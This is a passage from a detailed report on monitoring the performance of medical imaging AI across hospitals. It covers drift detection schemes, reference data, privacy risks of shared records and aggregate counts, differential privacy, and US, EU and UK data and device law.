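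The team then reset the threshold using the screens collected since the start. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service but only to 10.0% at the second, where the human reader recalled 4.7%. Rates also varied a lot from week to week, which Kelly and colleagues cite as a reason drift is hard to detect in screening.

The first live cases were a reasonable baseline for the recall rate, because the smaller service had 1,358 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. They would not have worked for sensitivity, because the two services found only 73 cancers during the whole deployment, less than half of the 155 needed in each period in the example above.

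Another weakness of using the first live cases as the baseline is that if the AI is already failing when monitoring starts, the failure becomes part of the baseline. Awais and Rehman recommend that a hospital validate an AI on representative local data before it goes live. That validation set can also serve as a reference with known labels.

### Five schemes on one set of breast scans

The simulation by Rafael-Palou and colleagues compares several of these references. Their AI uses MRI scans of breast cancer to estimate each patient's probability that chemotherapy before surgery will clear the tumour completely. The monitor looks for a change in the distribution of those probabilities and doesn't use the patients' outcomes.

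Four collections of scans represented four hospitals, with reference sets of 39, 171, 11 and 14 cases, the sizes in the table above. About 300 other cases represented live patients. The team resampled these to lengthen the series, inserted stretches of random values as artificial drift, and split each series into batches. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared each batch with the reference set and signalled drift if the p-value was below 0.05. The team tested three drift strengths, three durations and three batch sizes, and simulated each of the 27 combinations 500 times.

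The centralised scheme pooled all four hospitals' cases and ran one test against the combined reference of 235 cases. The other four schemes tested each hospital separately, each against a different baseline. One used the same 235 cases (the global reference), one used the hospital's own cases among those 235 (the site reference), one used the hospital's first batch of live cases, and one used an adaptive reference that starts as the global reference and moves towards the hospital's own data.

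In the results, sensitivity is the share of batches with drift that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of batches without drift that didn't. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations.

| Scheme | F1, test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.671 ± 0.150 | 0.551 | 0.927 | 0.746 |
| Global reference | 0.723 ± 0.195 | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.711 |
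| Site reference | 0.774 ± 0.187 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| First batch | 0.685 ± 0.368 | 0.657 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Adaptive | 0.743 ± 0.206 | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.761 |

Comparing a hospital with another hospital's patients can cause false alarms. The global reference caught 90% of the drift but also raised an alarm on 35% of the batches where nothing had changed. One hospital supplied 171 of the 235 cases, so the other three were compared mostly with its patients.

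The site reference did best even though two hospitals had references of only 11 and 14. Using a wrong reference apparently did more harm than using a small one. But a reference of 11 can reveal only very large gaps, so the high sensitivity suggests that the artificial drift was crude. Rafael-Palou and colleagues confirm that weaker and shorter drifts were harder to detect. Small references might have done much worse with a subtle drift.

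The first-batch scheme was the least stable. Its reference was a single batch, which, judging by the study's figures, is unlikely to have held more than about 20 cases. If those patients were unusual, every later test used an unrepresentative baseline.

### Does testing each hospital always beat centralising?

The evidence that per-hospital tests beat the centralised one is fairly good for the site reference but weaker for the other schemes.

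The first batch had the smallest advantage, 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 37 points between runs. That much variation doesn't prove that the averages are equal, but it makes them a poor guide to a single deployment. A rough calculation, treating the runs as independent and normally distributed, suggests that a random run with the site reference would beat a random centralised run two times in three, while a random first-batch run would do so barely more than half the time.

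The ranking also changed between the two halves of the data. On the training half, which the team used to try out settings, the centralised scheme scored 0.746, beating the global reference (0.711) and the first batch (0.679). Only the site reference and the adaptive scheme won on both halves.

The centralised scheme also raised the fewest false alarms, at 7% of quiet batches against 14% for the site reference. The difference grows when a coordinator watches every hospital. If false alarms are independent across the four hospitals, at least one hospital will raise a false alarm in about 44% of quiet rounds with the site reference and about 82% with the global one. A stricter limit for each hospital would reduce these false alarms but miss more drift. F1 doesn't reflect which of these two errors a hospital would rather make.

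The fairest test of pooling compares the centralised scheme with the global-reference scheme, because both use the same 235 cases and differ only in whether the hospitals' new cases are combined. Testing each hospital's cases separately raised F1 by 5 points on one half of the data and lowered it by 3.5 on the other. Replacing the global reference with each hospital's own raised F1 by 5 points on one half and 12.5 on the other. In this study, the choice of reference had a more consistent effect than the choice between pooled and separate tests.

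The artificial drift favoured separate tests. The simulation placed it at random in the series, so the hospitals apparently drifted at different times, and cases from hospitals that hadn't drifted would have diluted the signal in the pooled test. A vendor update that changed every hospital's scores on the same day would have suited the centralised scheme better. Rafael-Palou and colleagues acknowledge that the study also didn't measure whether the AI's predictions got worse.

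It does suggest one simple role for a coordinator. Each hospital's monitor can send a yes or no for each batch on whether it detects drift, and the share of hospitals sending yes at the same time gives a severity score. With site references, this score identified drift at several hospitals at once with an F1 of 0.876, compared with 0.837 for the adaptive scheme and about 0.75 for the other two.

### A reference that learns

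The adaptive scheme suits a new site, which has no reference of its own. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and records the share of patients whose predicted probability falls in each. For every bin it then calculates

P_ref = λ × P_global + (1 − λ) × P_centre

P_global is the share in the global reference, P_centre is the share among the hospital's own recent patients, and λ is the weight on the global reference. λ starts at 1 and decays at a rate of 0.1.

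Suppose that 40% of patients in the global reference score below 0.3, compared with 60% of the hospital's own patients. If λ, the weight on the global reference, starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 with each update, the share in the blended reference rises from 40% to 42% after one update and 50% after five. A test against the blended reference gradually stops flagging the hospital's normal patients as drift.

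Updating the reference could add faulty data to it, so the scheme does this only if the latest batch raised no alarm and its p-value is lower than the last one recorded. The first condition keeps out obvious drift. The second is harder to justify, because a lower p-value means the batch looks less like the reference. After a batch with a p-value of 0.60, the scheme would update the reference for a batch with 0.40 but not for one with 0.70, which matches the reference better.

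Neither condition stops a slow decline. Suppose a hospital screens 400 women a month, and its AI's recall rate starts at 12% and rises by half a point a month. The difference between two months varies by about 2.3 points by chance alone, so a monitor that compares each month with the one before will almost never detect the rise. In the sixth month the rate reaches 15%, and a single month's test against a fixed baseline of 12% has a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change. An adaptive reference falls somewhere between the two, depending on how fast it updates.

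A hospital can keep a frozen copy of its early data and compare new data with both that copy and the network's data. If the new data differ from the network's but not from the early data, the hospital has probably always been different, and someone should check once whether the AI suits its patients. If they differ from the early data but not from the network's, something has changed, perhaps a new scanner of a kind that other hospitals already use. A difference from both deserves the most urgent review. Running both tests raises the false alarm rate, so each needs a stricter limit.

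### Comparing new scans with the developer's training data

The developer's training data would make a large baseline, and the natural one for detecting images unlike any the AI learned from, on which it is most likely to fail. But developers rarely ship their training images with the product, because the collections are too large, too valuable or too private.

*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the comparison without moving either side's images. The method trains a small neural network to tell one new scan apart from the training images and measures how long this takes. The network quickly separates a scan with a feature that no training image has, such as a pacemaker, but takes longer if the scan resembles the training images.

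The developer copies the AI's image-reading layers and sends a copy to the hospital. In each round, the developer trains its copy to output "no" for the training images, and the hospital trains its copy to output "yes" for the new scan. The hospital sends back its adjusted copy, and the developer averages the two, with a weight of 0.8 on its own. The rounds stop once the network has output "yes" for the scan five times in a row and outputs "no" for at least 85% of the training images. The score is the number of rounds, and a low score marks the scan as unusual. Randomly cropping or flipping the images during training keeps the network from memorising the scan.

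If each side takes one training step per round and its weight matches its share of the images, the result is mathematically identical to training in one place with all the images. In practice, both sides take more steps per round to reduce communication, so the match is approximate.

Wagner and colleagues tested the method on images with pacemakers, rulers or text that the training images lacked, and on microscope slides from different equipment, stains or cancers. The version in the table compares each scan only with training images of the class the AI predicted for it, so the hospital must also send that prediction.

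| Unusual images | AUC, *DIsoN* | AUC, best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with pacemakers | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Skin photographs with rulers | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Breast ultrasound with text | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Slides with moderate differences | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Slides from very different applications | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The method beat the alternatives on everything except the most obvious differences, but an AUC of 0.69 is not much use for a decision about one patient. The slides with moderate differences are also the closest of these tests to a new scanner or laboratory process, the kind of change hospital monitoring most often has to detect.

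It is also slow, at 40 seconds to four minutes per image. A hospital with 400 scans a month would need 4 to 27 hours of computing, with the developer's machines running at the same time. For monitoring, the hospital could check a random sample of scans each month and watch whether the share of unusual ones rises, though Wagner and colleagues didn't test this. A rise would show that the hospital's images had become less like the training data, but not that the AI had become less accurate.

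## What shared records and shared statistics can reveal about patients

In Wagner and colleagues' method, the scan stays in the hospital, but the developer receives a neural network that the hospital has trained to recognise it. Such a network can reveal information about the patient. The records without names that a central registry collects and the counts that a federated coordinator receives can do the same. A neighbour or employer who already knows a little about a patient may be able to learn more from the records or the counts.

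### What a record without a name gives away

Assess-AI receives the date of each scan, the patient's demographics and the report text. Suppose a hospital performs 13 head CTs a day, and each record shows the date and the patient's sex and year of birth. If the patients' ages ranged evenly over 70 years, about 92% of them would be the only person of their age and sex scanned that day. Head CT patients are mostly older, so the true share would be lower, but most would still be unique. A colleague who knew that a 58-year-old man had gone there for a head CT on 3 March could probably pick out his record and read the whole report.

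If the record showed only the month, about 6% would be unique. The month is precise enough for much monitoring, since the jump in the Scottish recall rate was obvious in monthly figures. But matching a change to the day of a scanner upgrade requires the exact date.

Report text is harder to anonymise. Software can remove names and record numbers because they follow patterns, but it can miss a phrase like "fell from the church roof during repairs", which would identify the patient to anyone in the town. Radiologists also mention earlier operations, cancers and suspected assaults because these affect how they read the scan, and a rare diagnosis can identify a patient by itself.

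Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026), in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, note that researchers have repeatedly broken conventional anonymisation, for example by linking records to other data sets. They consider conventional anonymisation better suited to parties that trust one another, and a registry with contracted members fits that description better than a public download does. Each hospital could extract the labels itself so that the registry never receives the report text, but the registry would then be unable to relabel old reports with a better language model.

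Pooling also increases what a single breach can expose. *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026) points out that an intruder on a central server gets every centre's raw records without having to reconstruct them. Twenty hospitals that each send 400 reports a month would put 480,000 reports in one place within five years. Each hospital would still hold its own 24,000, so the registry would add a target without removing any. If the registry were as easy to break into as an average hospital, the expected number of exposed records would double. If it were ten times harder to break into, the number would rise by a tenth. The registry's copies are also worth less to a thief because they lack names.

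Federated monitoring has a milder form of this problem. The same software runs at every hospital and can read its records, so a single flaw could expose them all. Bujotzek, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Monitoring Framework for Data Exploration and Progress Tracking*, reduced one such risk in a network of all 38 German university clinics, which tracks the progress of research studies. They packaged each clinic's figures in the standard file format for medical images, so no clinic had to open another network port.

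### Counts that describe one person

A count can reveal as much as a record if it covers very few people. If a hospital reports that it scanned one child in May and found one child with a bleed, anyone who knows which child was scanned learns the diagnosis.

Larger groups can give a patient away in combination. Suppose a hospital reports these figures for its ten bleeds in a month:

| Group | Bleeds | Missed by the AI |
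|---|---|---|
| Women | 4 | 1 |
| Men | 6 | 0 |
| Scanner A | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner B | 3 | 1 |

Every group has at least three patients, but the only missed bleed was in a woman scanned on scanner B. If only one of the four women was scanned on B, anyone who knows who she was can work out that the AI missed her bleed.

*DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) automates this kind of reasoning. The program searches for a set of records that fits all the published counts, then for another that also fits but gives the target a different sensitive detail. If there is no second set, the detail is certain. Otherwise, a statistical model picks the most likely value. On US Census Bureau data, the attack had a true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The attacker had to know the target's other details, know that nobody else in the data shared them, and have a similar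 data set. Mao and colleagues conclude that "aggregation alone is not sufficient to protect privacy".

They tested releases with fewer than one count per person. The example above has eight counts for ten patients, and a hospital that also broke down its bleeds by age and type would soon exceed one count per patient.

Subtracting one report from the next can also single out a patient. If a hospital reports 10 bleeds with 1 missed, and a week later corrects this to 11 with 2 missed, the added patient had a bleed that the AI missed. Colleagues may well know whose diagnosis changed that week. Frequent updates make this easier. On a dashboard that refreshes as quickly as that of FAMOS, the totals could change after every X-ray, and each change would describe one patient.

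The data that leaves a hospital also depends on how the software is set up. Bujotzek and colleagues designed their system to collect only aggregate figures, but they concede that it "does not inherently guarantee" privacy. It will transmit any patient data that a connected program supplies in the right text format. FAMOS also shares only aggregates, but Luis and colleagues published a plot of its input test that has a point for every X-ray and labels the outliers with case IDs. Someone at the hospital might be able to match a case ID to a patient, though it would mean nothing to an outsider.

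### Finding one person in thousands of averages

The classic attack on aggregate statistics comes from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to tell whether a known person's DNA is in a mixture from many people. At each of many points in the genome, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given variant, which the method records as Y = 0, 0.5 or 1. It compares Y with the variant's frequency in the mixture, M, and in a reference population, P:

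D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

D is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the population. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 50% in the population, and the person has two copies. Adding that person to a mixture of 100 people raises the variant's expected frequency in the mixture from 50% to 50.5%, so D is about 0.005. Chance differences at a single variant are much larger, but over tens of thousands of variants they mostly cancel and the small shifts add up.

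Homer and colleagues identified every contributor to laboratory DNA mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false positives. Testing 50,000 genetic variants worked as well as testing all 504,605, and a parent's DNA was enough to detect their child's in a mixture. The same calculation works on the variant frequencies that genetic studies used to publish as safe summaries. Finding someone in a study's patient group reveals that they have the disease.

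Monitoring reports contain far fewer figures than genetic studies. If an attacker knows a person's value for each of m independent averages taken over n people, the evidence that the person is included is roughly √(m/n) standard deviations. With 50,000 genetic variants and 1,000 people, that is about 7, which makes inclusion nearly certain. A monthly report with 30 averages over 400 patients gives 0.27, barely better than guessing. The same 30 averages over the 10 patients with bleeds would give 1.7, which is a hint that someone is in the group, and being in that group reveals a diagnosis.

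Some monitors would share many more figures. FAMOS describes each X-ray with 27 components. If hospitals shared the averages, variances and covariances of those components, each batch would produce 405 figures. For a batch of 100 X-rays, the rule gives 2 standard deviations. An attacker would need the patient's X-ray to use these figures, and would learn only that the X-ray was in the batch.

An exact ROC curve reveals more, because it has a step for every patient. From the highest AI score to the lowest, the curve moves up for each patient with the disease and right for each patient without it. A curve that goes up, up, right, up, right therefore gives five patients' diagnoses in order of score. In a simulation, *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues* (2013) used the points of such a curve and part of the underlying data to recover every missing diagnosis exactly,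 but only the rank of each missing score. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) describes a simple version for one unknown diagnosis, in which the attacker tries both answers and keeps the one that reproduces the curve.

Few attackers outside the hospital would hold all the other patients' records. Histograms of scores are a more practical concern, because hospitals in a federated network would send them every month. With 100 bins and 10 diseased patients whose scores are evenly spread, about nine of the ten would be alone in a bin. The hospital would in effect be sending those patients' individual scores, rounded to the nearest hundredth.

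### Attacks on training and attacks on monitoring

Most privacy research on federated systems concerns training, in which hospitals repeatedly send a coordinator their updates to a shared model. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, warns that an attacker with access to the server could use these updates to reconstruct or infer patient data, and that one compromised hospital can endanger the others' data. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, write that tests of whether a patient was in the training data work best on small training sets, so small hospitals are more exposed. They add that the defences need more computing power than many healthcare organisations have.

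These attacks don't apply directly to monitoring, because an update can contain millions of numbers shaped by individual patients, while a monthly report might contain a few dozen counts. McWeeney's table of risks lists aggregated data as low-risk and rare conditions as high-risk, but a count of missed bleeds in children would fit both descriptions.

Published attacks on aggregate figures have used DNA, census tables, ROC curves and people's movements. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) studies whether repeated counts of people in different places reveal who is in the data, and *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) studies the same problem for protected counts. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the figures that a medical AI monitor sends out. Luis and colleagues call the FAMOS outputs non-identifiable but report no test of this.

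Hospitals could run such a test themselves. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing biological pathways, sites share totals that resemble covariances, which can still reveal who is in the data. After training, each site can attack the finished model using its own data. If the model reveals too much, the site can block the release and withdraw. Hospitals in a monitoring network could do the same with a trial month's report.

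### Hiding small counts and single hospitals

The simplest protection is small-cell suppression, which means leaving out any count below a set minimum. It works badly for monitoring because monitoring depends on small counts. Suppose the minimum is 5. In a month with 10 bleeds, an AI with 90% sensitivity misses one on average, or two if its sensitivity drops to 80%. At 80%, it would miss five or more in only 3% of such months, so the hospital would almost always withhold the number of missed bleeds. It would also have to withhold the number of detected bleeds, or readers could subtract it from the total to find the number missed.

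A looser rule sets a minimum for the number of patients behind a figure, not for the figure itself. Schalk, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, let a site share a sum only if at least q values went into it. With q = 5, a hospital could still report a useful figure such as 1 miss among 10 bleeds. In the earlier table, the rule would hide the figures for the four women and the three patients on scanner B. But readers could recover these by subtracting the men's or scanner A's figures from the hospital's total, so the hospital would have to withhold the men's and scanner A's figures too.

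Secure aggregation hides each hospital's figure from the coordinator. Suppose hospital A has 1 miss and hospital B has 3, and they agree on a secret random number, 57. Hospital A adds it and sends 58, while hospital B subtracts it and sends −54. The coordinator adds the two and gets the correct total, 4, but can't work out either hospital's count. Real protocols draw the random numbers from a much larger range. Xu and Cormode note that modern versions still work if some participants drop out.

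The total itself can still reveal an individual hospital's figure. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A coordinator that can request one total for 20 hospitals and another for 19 of them can work out the twentieth hospital's figure.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a patient from a published figure, even if they hold every other patient's record. The hospital adds random noise so that any given result is at most e^ε times as likely with the patient's record as without it. That factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1. For a count, which one patient can change by at most 1, the usual choice is Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 1.4 at ε = 1.

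Rahimian and colleagues give the example of a patient deciding whether to join a trial. The patient has a heart condition that adds two percentage points to the risk of a stroke, and a stroke would cost the patient's insurer $30,000. If the insurer found out about the condition, it would raise the premium by $600. If the researchers published their results using differential privacy with ε = 1, the insurer could infer only enough to raise the premium by about $5. Even so, large-scale uses of differential privacy in healthcare remain rare.

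The guarantee weakens each time the same patient's data goes into another release. Xu and Cormode give the total as T × ε for T releases. With monthly reports at ε = 1, a patient scanned once has a total of 1, but a patient scanned every month for a year has a total of 12. The factor e¹² is over 160,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Breakdowns also add to the total. A hospital that reports its bleeds by sex, by scanner and by age has to use ε = ⅓ for each breakdown to keep the total at 1, which triples the noise.

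Methods for publishing a private ROC curve sometimes use the same random noise for a long stretch of the curve. In an example in *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2025), half of the noisy curve was above the true one and the other half was below it. Smoothing brought it much closer to the true curve. If a monitor compared unsmoothed curves from two different months, the noise could look like a change in the AI.

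### What the noise costs

Suppose each hospital publishes its monthly counts of hits (bleeds that the AI found) and misses, with ε = 1. Each patient with a bleed is in only one of the two counts, so both can have the full ε. If the AI's true sensitivity is S and the hospital has N bleeds, the noise gives the published sensitivity a standard deviation of about

√(2 × [(1 − S)² + S²]) / (ε × N)

With a sensitivity of 90%, the noise is 1.28/N, where N is the number of bleeds. For a hospital with 10 bleeds, the added noise is 0.13, which is larger than the 0.095 sampling error that chance already causes.

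Twenty such hospitals have 200 bleeds a month in total. If noise is added once, to the total, the noise in the pooled sensitivity is 0.006, against a sampling error of 0.021. Xu and Cormode describe how the hospitals can add this noise jointly, without anyone seeing the exact total. Each hospital adds a small random amount, the difference between two draws from a gamma distribution, and the 20 amounts sum to exactly one draw of Laplace noise. One hospital's share has a standard deviation of about 0.3, too little to protect its own count, so secure aggregation has to hide the separate figures. Without secure aggregation, each hospital must add a full draw of Laplace noise, and the noise in the pooled sensitivity rises to 0.029.

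| Published figure | Sampling error | Noise | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 10 bleeds | 0.095 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 20 hospitals, noise added once | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| 20 hospitals, noise added at each | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.036 |

Where the noise is added also affects how easily a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% can be detected. If all 20 hospitals have the fault, a pooled test on one month's data has a 99% chance of detecting it, whether or not noise is added once to the pooled counts. If each hospital adds its own noise, the chance drops to 85%. To detect the fall at one hospital from its noisy monthly counts, a coordinator would need about 170 bleeds, or 17 months of data, compared with 69 bleeds, or 7 months, without noise. Under the stricter limit for testing 20 hospitals at once, noise lengthens the wait from 14 months to about 3 years.

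ROC curves follow the same pattern. Xu and Cormode found that the error stayed low on their data sets at ε = 1 or below, but the part of the error caused by noise shrinks roughly as 1/(ε × number of diseased patients). This part is therefore about 20 times larger for one of these hospitals than for the network.

Schalk and colleagues add noise to each patient's score instead of to the counts. In their simulations, the AUC was usually within 0.01 of the true value. They recommend checking the accuracy separately for models whose scores are highly sensitive to changes in a patient's data, because those models need more noise.

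Reporting less often helps a single hospital, because each release adds the same amount of noise however many patients it covers. If the hospital published one total after 8 months, the coordinator could detect the fall to 80% from about 82 bleeds, close to the 69 it would need without noise. But a much worse failure in the first month would go unreported until then.

Protection therefore has almost no effect on the usefulness of the pooled figure, which can hide a failure at one hospital, but it makes the hospital's own figure, which would show the failure, much less useful. The hospital can still test its exact counts on its own computers, so the delay in detecting a failure mainly affects hospitals that have no staff to do this and rely on the coordinator to notice.

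## What data law, contracts and money allow

A hospital that relies on a coordinator to notice when an AI is failing needs a legal way to send the coordinator useful data. US, EU and UK law all allow hospitals to pool records for monitoring, but the legal work varies. An American hospital may need only one standard contract, while a European registry may need a separate legal basis in each country. Sharing only results instead of records is simpler, though the hospital must still comply with data protection law.

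### What US hospitals can send

The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers almost every US hospital. It gives hospitals several ways to share records for monitoring without asking each patient.

If a hospital de-identifies the records, the rule no longer applies to them. The usual method, called safe harbor, removes 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than the year. That makes drift very hard to find. Suppose an AI's recall rate jumps from 12% to 36% on 1 October after a scanner upgrade. A registry that knew only the year of each scan would see 18% for that year and 36% for the next. It couldn't distinguish a jump from a slow rise, or link the change to the upgrade. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which might allow the records to keep the month.

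A limited data set drops names, street addresses and record numbers but keeps dates, ages and postcodes. Hospitals can share one for research, public health or "health care operations", which include quality improvement. The recipient has to sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients.

Assess-AI relies on a business associate agreement. Under HIPAA, an organisation that signs one can handle identifiable records on a hospital's behalf and combine several hospitals' records to compare the quality of their care, but it must protect those records. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI as a quality-improvement registry, which is exempt from review by a research ethics board. A hospital that already belongs to another of the College's registries can add Assess-AI by ticking a box. The agreement also makes it less serious if staff fail to remove a name from a report, because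 the organisation that receives it has a legal duty to protect it.

This arrangement depends on what the records are used for. If the registry's staff used the same records to publish a general finding, such as which products fail on which scanners, the work might count as research, which has its own rules on consent and ethics review. The registry can therefore warn a hospital about its own AI more easily than it can tell everyone else.

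HIPAA also lets hospitals give records to the manufacturer of a regulated device for post-market surveillance. A vendor could use this permission to run centralised monitoring of its own product at every customer.

US privacy law therefore neither forbids a registry nor delays it much, yet Assess-AI had only 24 facilities by the end of 2025. Something else is probably keeping other facilities from joining.

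### What European hospitals can send

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Exceptions for managing health services, for the safety of care and medical devices, and for scientific research could all cover monitoring. Each depends on EU or national law, so a registry with hospitals in France and Germany may need a separate justification for each country. Hospitals could ask patients for consent instead, but patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, which would bias the monitoring results.

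Removing names doesn't take a record outside the GDPR if someone can still trace it to a patient. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A registry that received exact dates, ages and report text would struggle to meet that condition, because many of its records would be the only ones from that day with those details.

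The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will create a common procedure for getting access to health records. From 26 March 2029, hospitals will have to make records available for approved purposes, which include testing and evaluating the algorithms in medical devices. Genetic data and a few other categories follow in March 2031. A national body will decide on each application. Approved applicants can analyse the records in a secure computing environment and take out only anonymous results. The arrangement is centralised because one analyst sees records from many hospitals, but without ever getting a copy.

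The procedure looks slow for monitoring. The national body has three months to decide and can take three more, and hospitals then have up to three months to deliver the records. In the earlier example, a pooled test needed only 10 days of data to find a fault shared by 20 hospitals. The procedure might work as an alarm system if a single permit covered repeated deliveries. Otherwise it suits occasional evaluations.

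The UK has its own version of the GDPR and a common-law duty of confidentiality. A hospital's staff can audit their own AI as part of running the service. A hospital in England or Wales generally needs approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 to send identifiable records elsewhere without patients' consent for a purpose other than their own care. Scotland has a separate approval panel, so a registry covering both FAMOS sites, Leeds and Glasgow, would probably need two approvals. Each hospital would also do its own data protection assessment. A project that counts as research also needs research approvals, often including one from an ethics committee.

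### Federated monitoring still needs permission

Hospitals in a federated network avoid much of this because patient records stay where they are. But a hospital that counts the bleeds an AI missed is still processing patients' data, and it needs a lawful purpose for that even if the result is a single number.

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* that a calculation in federated research is unauthorised processing if it runs outside the approved institution, after the approval has expired or for another purpose, even if no record moves. They had earlier reviewed 89 federated methods for healthcare and found that 87 didn't check the identity of the computers taking part. Their software compares each request with the study's approvals and refuses it if anything is missing.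 They installed it at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Routine quality monitoring usually needs fewer approvals than research, but a hospital still has to know who is requesting figures from its computers and why.

The coordinator may have legal duties too. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about notes Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, that an organisation can share responsibility for personal data without having access to it. A coordinator that decides what the hospitals calculate, and for what purpose, could share responsibility in the same way and would then need an agreement with each hospital.

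The results are usually not personal data, unless a count covers so few patients that it identifies one of them. A network that wants all its reports to be treated as anonymous therefore has to control how it reports small counts.

### Manufacturers have the duty, hospitals have the data

Device law puts most of the responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer.

| Rules | Manufacturer | Hospital |
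|---|---|---|
| US device reporting rules | Reports deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days | Reports deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Tracks safety and performance for the device's whole life; reports serious incidents within 15 days | No general duty, though some countries require incident reports |
| Great Britain's rules, from 16 June 2025 | Runs a surveillance plan; reports serious incidents within 15 days | No general duty |
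| EU AI Act, from 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Collects and analyses performance data for the product's whole life | Follows the instructions, watches for problems, reports them and keeps the AI's logs for at least six months |

The US system depends on someone noticing an event. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes how badly this suits AI. The FDA's database collects reports of individual failures, not figures on a device's overall performance. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports on AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and most of the reports described the problem only as a "malfunction". Across all devices, nearly a third of reports arrive late, usually by more than six months. Of the recalls of AI devices, 43% happen in the first year after clearance.

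Better compliance with the reporting rules would not solve the problem. If an AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital with 10 bleeds a month, it misses two bleeds a month instead of one. A doctor who discovers a missed bleed can't tell whether the AI would have missed it before the fall in sensitivity. The harm is visible only in the rate of missed bleeds, which the rules don't require anyone to report.

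In September 2025, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive describes a clear split among the more than 100 responses. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, the American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to make manufacturers do the monitoring. Requirements would range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. The American College of Surgeons also thought vendors should be responsible. AdvaMed, which represents device companies, opposed new requirements and said existing quality rules were enough.

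"Locked" models don't change by themselves, so they can't adapt to a new scanner, which is a reason to monitor them. The Scottish mammography AI was locked, and its recall rate tripled after the scanner upgrades. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, however, argued that locked models carry less risk and may not need monitoring after sale.

Shifting the duty of monitoring to manufacturers, as the hospitals want, would still leave hospitals with a good deal of work. A manufacturer can't measure sensitivity without learning which patients had the disease, and only hospitals know that. If 20 hospitals each used the same 10 products from 10 vendors, and every vendor ran its own scheme, the hospitals would have to set up a total of 200 data connections. A shared registry or federated network would need 20 connections to hospitals and 10 to vendors. That work might give hospitals a reason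 to join a common scheme.

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who runs the nonprofit safety organisation ECRI, said that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) notes that he gave no contract value or timetable, and that ECRI was still looking for hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit US hospitals until March 2027, and that the project will involve 12 months of data and public dashboards. Yesil calls this a nationwide real-time surveillance system, which is more than Schabacker promised. Hospitals deciding whether to join will care a great deal about whether they will send ECRI their records or only their results.

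New US rules may take longer. In August, FDA (2026) asked for views on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale, and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA guidance sets out what the agency expects but doesn't bind companies as a regulation would.

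In Europe, a 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in medical devices, including the monitoring duty, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Negotiators rejected a proposal to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. The high-risk rules will not apply to products already on the market by 2 August 2028 until their design changes significantly, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment also clarifies who benefits from this grace period. An AI like the Scottish one, whose design stayed the same while the scanners changed, could remain exempt for years, though its manufacturer would still have to monitor it under the Medical Device Regulation.

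According to a consensus paper from the European Society of Radiology, only 29% of the hospitals, departments and clinicians who use medical AI consider themselves familiar with EU device and surveillance rules. Carey's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment* lists some of the paper's recommendations. Manufacturers should give users the AI's baseline accuracy with a confidence interval, so a small hospital would not have to estimate everything itself. They should also monitor through common standards on shared platforms, instead of building a separate system for every product. The platform should record users' complaints and show them to other doctors in the same institution, though this recommendation alone would not let other hospitals see them.

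### How long hospitals keep the evidence

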